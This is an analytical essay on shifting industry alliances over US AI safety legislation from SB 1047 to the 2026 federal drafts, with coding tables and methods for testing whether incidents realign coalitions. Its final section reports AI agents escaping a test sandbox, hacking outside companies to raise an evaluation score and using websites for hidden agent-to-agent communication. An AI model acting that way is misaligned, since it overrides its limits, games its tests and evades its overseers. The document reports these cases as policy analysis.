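Anthropic set out its position in two letters, though accounts of that position contradict one another. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill in its current form. It wanted lawmakers to remove the planned Frontier Model Division, a new oversight body, and to let companies decide what their safety protocols contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no protocol, ignored it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe did happen, a poor protocol would make the developer more likely to be liable. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of the bill's 72 hours. It promised to support the bill if lawmakers made all its amendments, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only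 some.

The amended bill included some of the changes Anthropic had requested in its letter. It had no Frontier Model Division and gave the state much less power to act before a disaster. Wiener said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns (Los Angeles Times, 2024), but he told KQED that he had made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor during a budget deficit. Anthropic's letter was therefore not the only reason for the changes.

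On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". It still disliked the short reporting deadline, the whistleblower clauses and the checks on cloud customers, and it did not ask him to sign the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported the letter as an announcement of support. Longterm Wiki's *California SB 1047* lists Anthropic among the bill's industry opponents. That is closer to the July letter, although Anthropic promised support there too, if its conditions were met. A coder who has to choose between "support" and "oppose" will misrepresent at least one of the two letters.

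The legislature gave the bill final approval on August 29, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to Longterm Wiki, he objected that it regulated models by their size rather than their risk.

### From SB 53 to Illinois

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and industry experts. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which became law in 2025. A California Senate press release describes it as codifying safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. The law didn't require a "kill switch", and companies with annual revenue below $500 million only had to disclose an outline of their safety practices, as Gizmodo reported. Developers got 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic had asked for 15 days in 2024.

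This milder bill advanced more easily. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) records that it cleared three Senate committees that spring without a vote against it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This was much harsher than what the company had told Newsom about the amended SB 1047. Actors describe their old positions differently when it suits a new argument, so a researcher should code each dispute from documents written at the time.

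New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, lost its audit requirement before it became law, and Illinois's SB 315 revived the idea a year later. Schweikert reports that Illinois lawmakers were trying to establish a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. This helps explain why OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported a bill that required yearly audits.

### The split over Massachusetts

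Massachusetts then went further than Illinois. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, the bill that reached the state Senate floor in July 2026 would only have set up a commission to consider outside auditors, among other questions. After two days of debate, senators passed a version in which outside organisations would review leading developers' models at least once every 120 days. NEPM's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) reports that Anthropic was in town that week arguing for stronger protections. Anthropic may have influenced the change, but the timing doesn't prove it.

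The reviews differ from the Illinois audits in what they examine as well as how often they happen. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. Massachusetts reviewers would assess whether the model itself, whatever the plan said, could contribute to a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or destroyed $1 billion in property. Their findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

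Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people from the dangers lawmakers feared. In August it wrote to the negotiators and Senator Barry Finegold asking them to copy Illinois, and it later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026), a newsletter item that relays The Information's reporting. Google objected that no testing standards existed yet. Anthropic had used nearly the same argument against SB 1047 two years earlier. A discourse network that ignored dates could therefore link the two companies through that argument, even though they disagreed about the Massachusetts bill.

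OpenAI pursues what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states align their laws so that Congress can adopt them. It accused Anthropic of using a patchwork of heavy rules to push out competitors, while Anthropic said it was looking out for consumers. The reviews would apply to Anthropic's models too, which weakens the accusation. They could still favor Anthropic over OpenAI if Anthropic released models less often or already did most of the testing, but no one has established either here.

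According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, safety groups sided with Anthropic, while some local chambers of commerce worried about growth. At an Axios event covered in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026), Finegold spoke in front of a backdrop with Anthropic's logo. The logo suggests that Anthropic sponsored the event, which could reasonably be recorded as a weak tie between the company and the senator.

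By mid-November the provision was still with a conference committee, the legislators who reconcile the two chambers' versions. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) gives their deadline as January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey left the AI safeguards out of her proposal, and both she and the House would have to accept them.

### Should federal law override the states?

Congress could override these state laws, which lawyers call preemption. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for preemption in their comments on the AI Action Plan in early 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive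 Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then offered a trade in their draft of June 4. For three years, it would have suspended state laws on how companies develop AI models but left states free to regulate how people use them. In return, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

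The AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the draft's preemption clause. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

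Trade associations backed a bill with audits twice as frequent as those in Illinois. This suggests only weakly that the patchwork of state laws bothers industry more than audits do, because these were not the associations that fought SB 315, and they may have different members.

The authors later split the draft into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on July 23 and contains the rules on catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the act would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal. OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that such rules should be federal, and in 2024 the blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged the company to say whether it would support the same text if Congress passed it. OpenAI has since backed federal audits, which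 the FRONTIER Act would require, so its objection was more than an excuse to avoid all compulsory scrutiny. This is only a partial answer to the challenge, because the company has not endorsed the whole act, and the act isn't SB 1047.

The bill was changing again by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, so she may need his support less.

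### Counting agreements

The table gives each actor's position on four of these disputes. "Unknown" means the company did not immediately answer reporters. An actor marked "not checked" may well have taken a position.

| Actor | SB 1047, late August 2024 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Massachusetts reviews, 2026 | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oppose | Support | Oppose | Support |
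| Anthropic | Leaning towards support | Support | Support | Mixed: prefers federal rules, backs state laws meanwhile |
| Google | Oppose | Unknown | Oppose | Support |
| Meta | Oppose | Unknown | Not checked | Support |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Not checked | Not checked | Support, through the super PAC Leading the Future |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | Not checked | Not checked |
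| Future of Life Institute | Support | Not checked | Not checked | Oppose, if states could not go further |
| AFL-CIO | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Critical of the June 2026 draft |

The next table shows how often each pair agreed, out of the disputes on which both took a clear side. It counts Anthropic's August 2024 letter as support and leaves out its mixed position on preemption. It also includes SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed.

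| | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz | Chamber of Progress | Future of Life Institute | AFL-CIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic | | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | None |
| Google | | | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Meta | | | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
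| Andreessen Horowitz | | | | | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Chamber of Progress | | | | | | 0 of 1 | None |
| Future of Life Institute | | | | | | | 1 of 1 |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz look like a bloc. Anthropic agrees with OpenAI only on SB 315 and never agrees with the other three. Disputes over model weights would widen the gap between Anthropic and Meta, since the two companies made opposite requests about export controls on weights in 2025.

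These counts are fragile, though. Anthropic and OpenAI agree in one dispute out of four, but that would rise to two if Anthropic were coded by its July 2024 letter, as not supporting SB 1047. It would rise to three if OpenAI's position on SB 3444 were also coded by its later claim that it had never supported the liability shield. The pair can therefore look like habitual opponents or fairly reliable allies, depending on which accurately quoted statements are used. The bloc also rests on two or three disputes per pair, and Google's or Meta's view of SB 315 could break it up.

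### Belief, interest or different bills?

Shared belief would explain why some actors hardly move. The Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 1047 and SB 315, and the Future of Life Institute wanted binding rules throughout. Anthropic has been consistent in its reasons as well as its side. It told Newsom in a letter that it would rather have federal rules but feared Congress would act too late, and it said much the same in endorsing SB 53. It also wrote that prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. Its support for stricter state rules in 2026 fits that timetable. If Anthropic were inventing principles to suit each bill, it would be unlikely to have published the right schedule two years ahead.

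Still, this is modest evidence that Anthropic acted on belief, because commercial interest would lead it to the same positions here. In 2024 it said just as explicitly that the rules looked like a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", which also fits the commercial motive of making rivals catch up.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, supported SB 315 and opposed the Massachusetts reviews, which is harder to explain by a settled belief about regulation. Its interest in uniform rules explains the last two positions quite well. But the simplest explanation may be that the bills differed and the law already in force had changed.

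Political scientists often model such choices by placing bills and actors on a line. Suppose the line runs from lax to strict, an actor's preferred rule is at $x$, the existing law is at $q$ and a bill is at $b$. The actor supports the bill if it is closer than the existing law to what the actor wants:

$$|b-x|<|q-x|$$

If a bill is stricter than the existing law, $x$ must therefore be above the midpoint, $(b+q)/2$. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

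| Bill | Existing law, $q$ | Bill, $b$ | Midpoint | Chamber of Progress, $x=2$ | OpenAI, $x=4.5$ | Anthropic, $x=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| SB 315 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Oppose | Support | Support |
| Massachusetts | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | Oppose | Oppose | Support |

OpenAI sides with the Chamber of Progress, then with Anthropic, then splits from Anthropic again, although nobody's preferences have changed. An observer who saw only the votes might report two realignments. The existing law, $q$, matters as much as the bill. California and New York had already raised $q$ by the time Illinois acted, so SB 315 was a small step for companies that operate everywhere.

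The numbers were chosen to reproduce the record, so their match with it proves nothing. With only three actors and three bills, some set of numbers was likely to fit. A single scale of strictness is also too simple for Anthropic, which in 2024 objected to who would enforce the rules and when at least as much as to how strict they were. The Massachusetts proposal is strict about testing but gives the state no power to stop a model based on the results. That would satisfy part of Anthropic's 2024 objection, even though the company now accepts outside judgement of its models that SB 315 does not require.

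The idea can be tested when a bill changes and the actors stay the same. If the Massachusetts negotiators replace the 120-day reviews with Illinois-style audits, OpenAI should drop its opposition, and Anthropic should probably still prefer the weaker bill to no bill. If OpenAI still opposed the bill, that would suggest it objects to any additional state law. Trahan's rewrite, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, is an even better test. States could then pass stricter laws, as the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories asked the Senate to allow in September 2026, but this would also permit the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI wants to avoid. OpenAI and the Institute could therefore switch sides on the FRONTIER Act even if neither changed its views.

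## How to tell whether an incident changed an alliance

OpenAI might change sides on a bill because legislators have rewritten it, or because an AI system has caused harm and the public has found out. Differences between the bills may be enough to explain OpenAI's moves on SB 1047, SB 315 and the Massachusetts reviews. Anyone who attributes a change to an incident therefore has to show that the alliance would not have changed without it, even when the change came soon afterwards.

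### What each approach expects

The political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Groups that want a new policy can use such an event to recruit supporters before defenders of the existing policy have prepared a reply. A disaster has much less effect if no organised group uses it to press for change.

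AI incidents may not fit the last part of Birkland's definition, because a developer can know about one for weeks before anybody else does. The developer could then revise its position before the date when a researcher starts looking for a change.

Advocacy coalition theorists expect a shock to shift resources more than core beliefs. An accident can bring one coalition new money, public support or access to officials, or move the decision to another institution, while most people keep their beliefs. Markard, Suter and Ingold (2015), in *Socio-Technical Transitions and Policy Change*, note that theorists allow a decade or more between a shock and the resulting laws.

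Field analysts would expect incumbents to keep their authority after an incident, because a large laboratory has the lawyers, engineers and contacts to run its own investigation, announce reforms and advise the government on new rules. Actor-network theorists would expect the incident to bring in new actors, such as the operators of a damaged system or the investigators who can read its logs, and new people who claim to speak for the victims. On the interest-based view, actors change position if the incident changes their costs. A developer that faces new lawsuits, for example, may want a legal standard it can claim to have met.

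| Approach | Expected after an incident | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy coalitions | The same coalitions with a different balance of resources | Many actors quickly give up policy core beliefs |
| Field theory | Incumbents make concessions and keep their position | Challengers replace them as the recognised authorities |
| Actor-network theory | New actors and spokespersons redefine the problem | The same people argue over the same definitions |
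| Material interest | Actors move if their costs have changed | Actors move although their costs have not changed |

One change of side often fits several of these predictions. If a laboratory drops its opposition to state laws after an incident, an advocacy coalition theorist can call the opposition a secondary belief, a field analyst can call the change a concession by an incumbent, and an economist can point out that opposition had become expensive. It would be more informative if a company gave up a policy core belief when its costs had not changed, because neither secondary beliefs nor costs could then explain the change.

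### Comparing networks before and after

The researcher compares discourse networks from equal periods before and after the incident, for example 90 days each. The researcher lists the actors and claims before looking at anything said after the incident, and builds both networks in the same way. Hiding the dates from the people who code the statements helps, because a coder who expects a change in position may read one into an ambiguous press release.

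Extending the four-actor example shows this. At first, Lab 1, Lab 2 and the safety group all supported binding rules and outside audits, but Lab 2 wanted federal law to override state laws. Suppose that after an incident Lab 2 accepts state laws and nobody else changes position. The agreement scores, computed as before, are as follows.

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 and safety group | 0.86 | 0.86 |
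| Lab 1 and Lab 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Lab 2 and safety group | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Lab 2 and trade association | 0 | −0.67 |
| Lab 1 and trade association | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Safety group and trade association | −0.86 | −0.86 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the number of ties rises from one to three. The Jaccard index measures how much two such networks overlap. It divides the number of ties that appear in both networks by the number that appear in at least one:

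$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Here $E_1$ is the set of ties before the incident and $E_2$ is the set after it. The index is 1 if the two networks have the same ties and 0 if they have none in common. Only the tie between Lab 1 and the safety group appears in both periods, so the index is 1/3.

This apparent upheaval comes from one actor changing its mind about one claim. The result also depends on the cut-off. At 0.25, the same three ties exist in both periods and the index is 1, which would suggest no change. A researcher should therefore report results at several cut-offs, or the scores themselves. Lab 2's break with the trade association would appear only in a network of disagreements.

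Nothing so far shows that the incident caused the change. Networks also change in ordinary months, so the researcher should repeat the comparison on dates without an incident. If the overlap often falls to 1/3 on those dates too, the drop after the incident was not unusual.

The short history of AI policy makes this test weak. With 90 days on each side, every date takes up 180 days, so three quiet years have room for only six dates with separate periods. If the incident made no difference and all seven dates were equally likely to have the lowest overlap, the incident would still come out lowest one time in seven. Lowering that chance to one in 20, a common standard, would take 19 quiet dates, or more than nine quiet years. Using 30 days on each side would cut this to just over three years, but many actors say nothing about a bill in a given month.

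Long periods include other events, but they can capture effects that build up slowly. *The Politics of Environmental Networks* (Ocelík, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Kammerer and Ingold of Swiss climate policy, in which shared beliefs and coordination reinforced each other over time. If an incident forces two rival laboratories to work together on repairs, their positions may converge only months later.

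Another check is to compare the change with how the score moved on claims that have little to do with the incident. In the example, the score between the two labs rises by 0.67. If their score on copyright and chip exports rose by 0.4 over the same months, the labs were probably getting closer for some general reason, and only the remaining 0.27 would be specific to safety.

### Changes that are not changes of side

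People say more after an incident, and this alone can create ties. Suppose there are ten claims, two actors agree on all of them, and each comments on claims at random. In a quiet period each comments on three, and on average they have 0.9 in common, which gives a score of about 0.9/3, or 0.3. After an incident each comments on six, the average in common rises to 3.6, and the score rises to 3.6/6, or 0.6. The pair crosses the 0.5 cut-off even though neither actor's views changed.

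One remedy is to use only claims that an actor addressed in both periods. Another is to repeatedly draw equal-sized random samples of statements from each period and average the results. Researchers can also assume that an actor still holds its last recorded position, but this is risky with companies that later correct their statements, as OpenAI did over SB 3444.

Actors who were silent before the incident can have the same effect. In the example, suppose that Lab 2 does not move, but a union that had never commented on AI comes out in favour of binding rules, state laws and outside audits. The union scores 1 with Lab 1 and 0.86 with the safety group. The network again grows from one tie to three, with one tie appearing in both periods, so the Jaccard index is again 1/3 even though no actor changed sides.

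The researcher should therefore calculate the index once for actors who spoke in both periods and again for everyone. A large difference between the results would mean the incident mainly brought in new participants. Actor-network theorists expect to find new participants, so they would not treat the difference as an error to remove.

Some moves are already under way when an incident happens. For example, Anthropic's support for stricter state rules in 2026 fits the timetable it had published two years earlier. A comparison that starts only a few months before an incident could make such a change look like a result of the incident, so it helps to include several earlier periods. If the score between two companies had risen from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 before an incident, a score of 0.4 afterwards would only continue the trend.

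Other events, especially elections, can also distort the comparison. Ocelík and colleagues report that Leifeld and Fisher compared domestic political events with climate disasters and international events as sources of polarisation in American climate debates. Polarisation depended on political events such as elections and ratifications, and politicians used it to mobilise supporters. If an AI incident happens shortly before an election, an analyst could easily attribute to it statements that candidates would have made anyway. The quiet dates should therefore come from the same point in the political calendar where possible, such as the autumn before an earlier election.

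Even an event with no obvious link to the dispute can affect alliances, so a researcher who looks only for incidents related to the dispute may miss it. Ciordia and colleagues studied environmental coalitions in the Basque Country around 2011, when the armed group ETA abandoned violence. The end of this conflict over independence affected who was willing to work with whom on the environment.

### Nuclear policy after accidents

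Nuclear power offers some of the best precedents because its accidents have clear dates and its alliances have lasted long enough to study. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt examined why Sweden decided to hold a referendum on nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. He asked whether politicians had learned something from the accident that changed their view of nuclear power, or had acted to protect their political interests, as a party might by keeping an issue that divides its voters out of an election campaign.

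The thesis *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft* found that short-term interests mattered more than learning. Its evidence included internal government documents, according to a summary. Public statements could not have settled the question, because politicians can give the same speech whether they have learned from an accident or are worried about an election. Researchers studying AI companies usually lack such documents unless a lawsuit or leak produces them.

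Nohrstedt also found that Sweden's nuclear coalitions stayed stable, as the advocacy coalition framework predicts. Their structure opened up temporarily, but he argues that this did not affect policymaking in the crises. Sweden therefore made a major decision after an accident without a lasting realignment of its coalitions. The framework explains the reasons for the decision less well, since he did not find learning to be equally important.

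Markard and colleagues studied Swiss energy policy before and after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. They asked seven experts to rate the relevance of 70 organisations. They kept the 23 rated relevant or highly relevant, then added others with formal powers or from sectors such as housing and transport, for a total of 41. They read what these organisations had written in government consultations on energy in 2001, 2007 and 2013. Some had written nothing or too little, so the analysis covers 24, 29 and 31 organisations respectively.

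For the 2013 consultation, they coded 18 policy core beliefs on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the distance between two organisations by adding up the differences:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{18}|x_{ak}-x_{bk}|$$

where $x_{ak}$ is organisation $a$'s score on belief $k$. Two organisations that differ by one point on every belief are 18 apart, and so are two that hold opposite views on six beliefs and agree on the other twelve. Software then searched for the best way to group the organisations, and a split into two coalitions was the most robust.

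One coalition included centre and right-wing parties, the main business federation and the large electricity companies. The other included green and left-wing parties, environmental groups, the trade union federation and an association of clean-technology firms. These coalitions largely stayed the same despite Fukushima, but beliefs became more varied, and in 2013 a majority of the organisations supported the government's plan to phase out nuclear power and expand renewable energy.

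The study suggests that actors can change position on the most prominent question without changing coalition. Global Issues' *Swiss Bid Disputed Goodbye to Nuclear Energy* (2011) reported that most politicians in the centre parties had recently begun to support a nuclear exit. But two years later, those parties were still in the same coalition as the electricity companies when researchers looked at all 18 beliefs. A network based only on beliefs about nuclear power would have shown a large realignment.

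It is also hard to say how much of the change was due to Fukushima. According to Global Issues, a parliamentary election was due that autumn, and two-thirds of Swiss voters opposed new reactors even if electricity became more expensive. The accident probably caused much of the shift in opinion, so it may have influenced politicians by changing what they stood to lose. Much as in Sweden, an explanation based on interests fits at least as well as one based on learning.

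Comparing 2001 with 2007 could in principle show how much the coalitions changed without an accident. But the three consultations concerned different proposals, and Markard and colleagues had to change their coding for the earlier ones, for instance by dropping social justice because too few statements mentioned it. They also chose the organisations for their importance to the latest proposal, which came after Fukushima. An organisation that mattered in 2001 but had disappeared by 2013 would probably not be on the list, which could make the coalitions look more stable than they were.

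Markard and colleagues don't attribute everything that happened between 2007 and 2013 to the accident. Switzerland began to open its electricity market in 2009, and they think technological change altered both the policy question and the actors involved.

Comparing countries helps a little, because the same accident was news everywhere. Germany also turned against nuclear power after Fukushima. Schneider's study of that reversal, as summarised by Ocelík and colleagues, emphasises conditions that predated the accident, including a long environmental tradition, a successful Green Party and an electoral system that helped it. Whether a change happens at all may therefore depend on older alliances, with the incident affecting its timing.

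Statements made after an accident do not always lead to action. Swissinfo's *Lessening fears boost nuclear energy lobby* pointed out that the Swiss nuclear phase-out was legally little more than a declaration of intent, because banning new plants required changing the nuclear law or the constitution. The version of the new energy policy that the lower house approved in December 2014 let existing plants run for up to 60 years.

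Sweden is an even clearer case. Every option in its 1980 nuclear referendum included an eventual phase-out, according to Pawlik and Zylka (2026), in *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance*. But the last of the country's 12 large reactors joined the grid in 1985, and Sweden is now planning new ones. A map based on the parties' 1980 promises would wrongly show a country united against nuclear power in the long run.

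A researcher studying an AI incident should record what actors do as well as what they say. If a company announces that it now welcomes state laws but keeps funding a group that fights them, the funding is better evidence of its alliances than the announcement. A change of sides would be more convincing if the company left a trade association or lobbied for a bill it had previously opposed.

### AI policy without an accident

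Two studies of AI policy compare periods before and after a political event rather than an accident. Evers (2024), in *Talking Past Each Other?*, looked at whether the European Commission, Google and Microsoft agreed about "ethical AI" in documents from 2017 to June 2023. She distinguished using the same words from meaning the same thing.

While the rules were voluntary, all three favoured safety, privacy, accountability and fairness. They also treated unfairness mainly as a technical fault that engineers could remove. Their differences were easy to overlook. The Commission, for instance, expected voluntary guidance to lead to a law, while the companies thought the guidance was enough.

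The differences became open conflict once a binding law was expected. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have given authorities access to companies' training data and, in some cases, their source code. Google and Microsoft objected, citing security, trade secrets and data protection. The proposal also required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which Google called technically infeasible. The Commission and both companies still wanted stricter rules for riskier systems. But the companies preferred separate rules for each sector, which would set targets and let firms decide how to meet them, while the Commission wanted one law that prescribed procedures.

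A discourse network would probably link the companies to the Commission in the early documents but not in the later ones, so the Jaccard index would be low. That wouldn't show that an alliance had broken up, because they may never have agreed on anything more specific than the word "fairness". Evers thinks the prospect of a binding law pushed them to reveal their real preferences. A serious AI incident could do the same if legislators respond with a bill detailed enough to make companies say what they object to.

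A simple before-and-after comparison can also put the dividing line in the wrong place. Evers expected the 2021 proposal to be the turning point, but found that the companies had begun to express conflicting preferences after the Commission's White Paper in 2020. Splitting the periods at the proposal would have put part of the conflict in the "before" period.

Evers does not claim to show what caused the change. Much of the early evidence consists of principles, blog posts and videos, while the later evidence relies on responses to consultations in which the Commission asked for comments on specific plans. Companies might have raised the same objections in 2018 if asked. The study also covers only two companies, and one person selected and interpreted the passages.

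Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023), in *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems*, give a better idea of how much an AI debate can shift without an incident. They analysed 1,035 statements about AI from German newspapers, parliament and a government consultation between November 2017 and November 2019, recording which problem and which kind of solution each one mentioned. For newspapers and parliament, they compared the year before Germany adopted its national AI strategy in late 2018 with the year after.

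Newspapers gave more prominence to regulation and public investment, and less to solutions led by companies and other private bodies. Regulation also became more important in parliament, where speakers linked AI to more kinds of problems than before. The two debates therefore grew more alike within about a year, without an accident to explain it. If a German AI system had failed badly in autumn 2018, a researcher might well have attributed the new interest in regulation to that failure.

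Lemke and colleagues think the AI strategy itself probably explains much of the growing interest in regulation, so this period did include an event. They call the evidence for convergence tentative. One person coded the statements and another checked them, so they could not measure how often two independent coders would agree. Their networks link problems to solutions rather than actors to one another.

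Still, the study gives reason to expect alliances in AI policy to change a lot even without an incident. In a new policy area, actors have not yet agreed on what the problem is, and they often ally with people they already know because they cannot tell who shares their views. These alliances can change as members learn what the others want. The stability of Swiss energy coalitions is therefore a poor baseline for AI, and the quiet dates used for comparison should come from AI policy itself, even though it has only a few.

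## Did the 2026 AI incidents rearrange alliances?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents acted on their own initiative to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Seven weeks later, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all spoken in favour of slowing the most advanced work.

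The shock seems to have driven rivals together. To test this more fairly, this section compares what actors said in the 90 days before the disclosure (April 22 to July 20) with what they said in the 90 days from it (July 21 to October 18). The later period ends just before a spy scandal at Nvidia and the November elections, either of which could have changed alliances by itself.

The breach was one of several incidents, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Anthropic announced in July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed a fourth case on September 9. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* adds that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year. In the spring they had also taken over a German website and made it a message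 board for other agents. Company officials knew about the German case for weeks before the public did, so a timeline of OpenAI's change of mind that begins with press reports may start too late.

### Positions before the breach

Anthropic had already asked for binding rules. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay circulating by June 10, that requiring companies to disclose their safety practices was no longer enough. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism.

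Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited new capabilities as his reason, above all those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts. He named loss of control as a ground for blocking a model, and Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Both statements came about six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

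OpenAI's position was less definite. In a policy agenda online by June 23, it supported state efforts to align around the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. It had also backed yearly audits in Illinois, and it intended its "reverse federalism" to lead to a federal law. A generous coder could count this as support for binding national rules, but a strict one would not, because OpenAI had not yet asked for them.

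Both companies also had a complaint about the federal government, which by late June had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives at frontier companies considered this ad hoc oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Some of the industry's billionaires had donated to Trump expecting him to leave AI alone. Unpredictable orders give a company a commercial reason to want written rules, even if its agents have never attacked anyone.

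### From the employees' letter to the White House

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300.

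The statement doesn't mention the breach. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. The organisers may well have started collecting names before July 21, since the Future of Life Institute spent weeks doing so for its 2023 pause letter. The signatories' comments vary. Dawn Song wrote about agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

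OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. It expected that "at some point in the future" AI research might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI had used the words "at some point" in an earlier statement, and the 2023 pause letter replied that the point was now. Three years later, OpenAI still placed it in the future.

Another July letter, which defended open-weight models, had a different set of signatories. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic was not among them. Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published a position warning that authoritarian governments and criminals could misuse powerful models, but denied ever seeking a ban on open weights. The Next Web described the companies behind *Pacing the Frontier* as "the same labs" that had championed openness days earlier. That was wrong about Anthropic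 and would falsely link it to the open-weights letter.

OpenAI made its clearest move on September 9. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national regulation based on what a model can do, and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. According to The Business Times, the company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, and it urged Congress to act before adjourning in December. It also said that AI systems were not yet building their successors without people, and that developers should not pursue such fully autonomous self-improvement until they could do so safely.

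Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he gave two warning signs, early indications of self-improving AI and the Hugging Face breach. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes the desks, badges and company laptops they would get.
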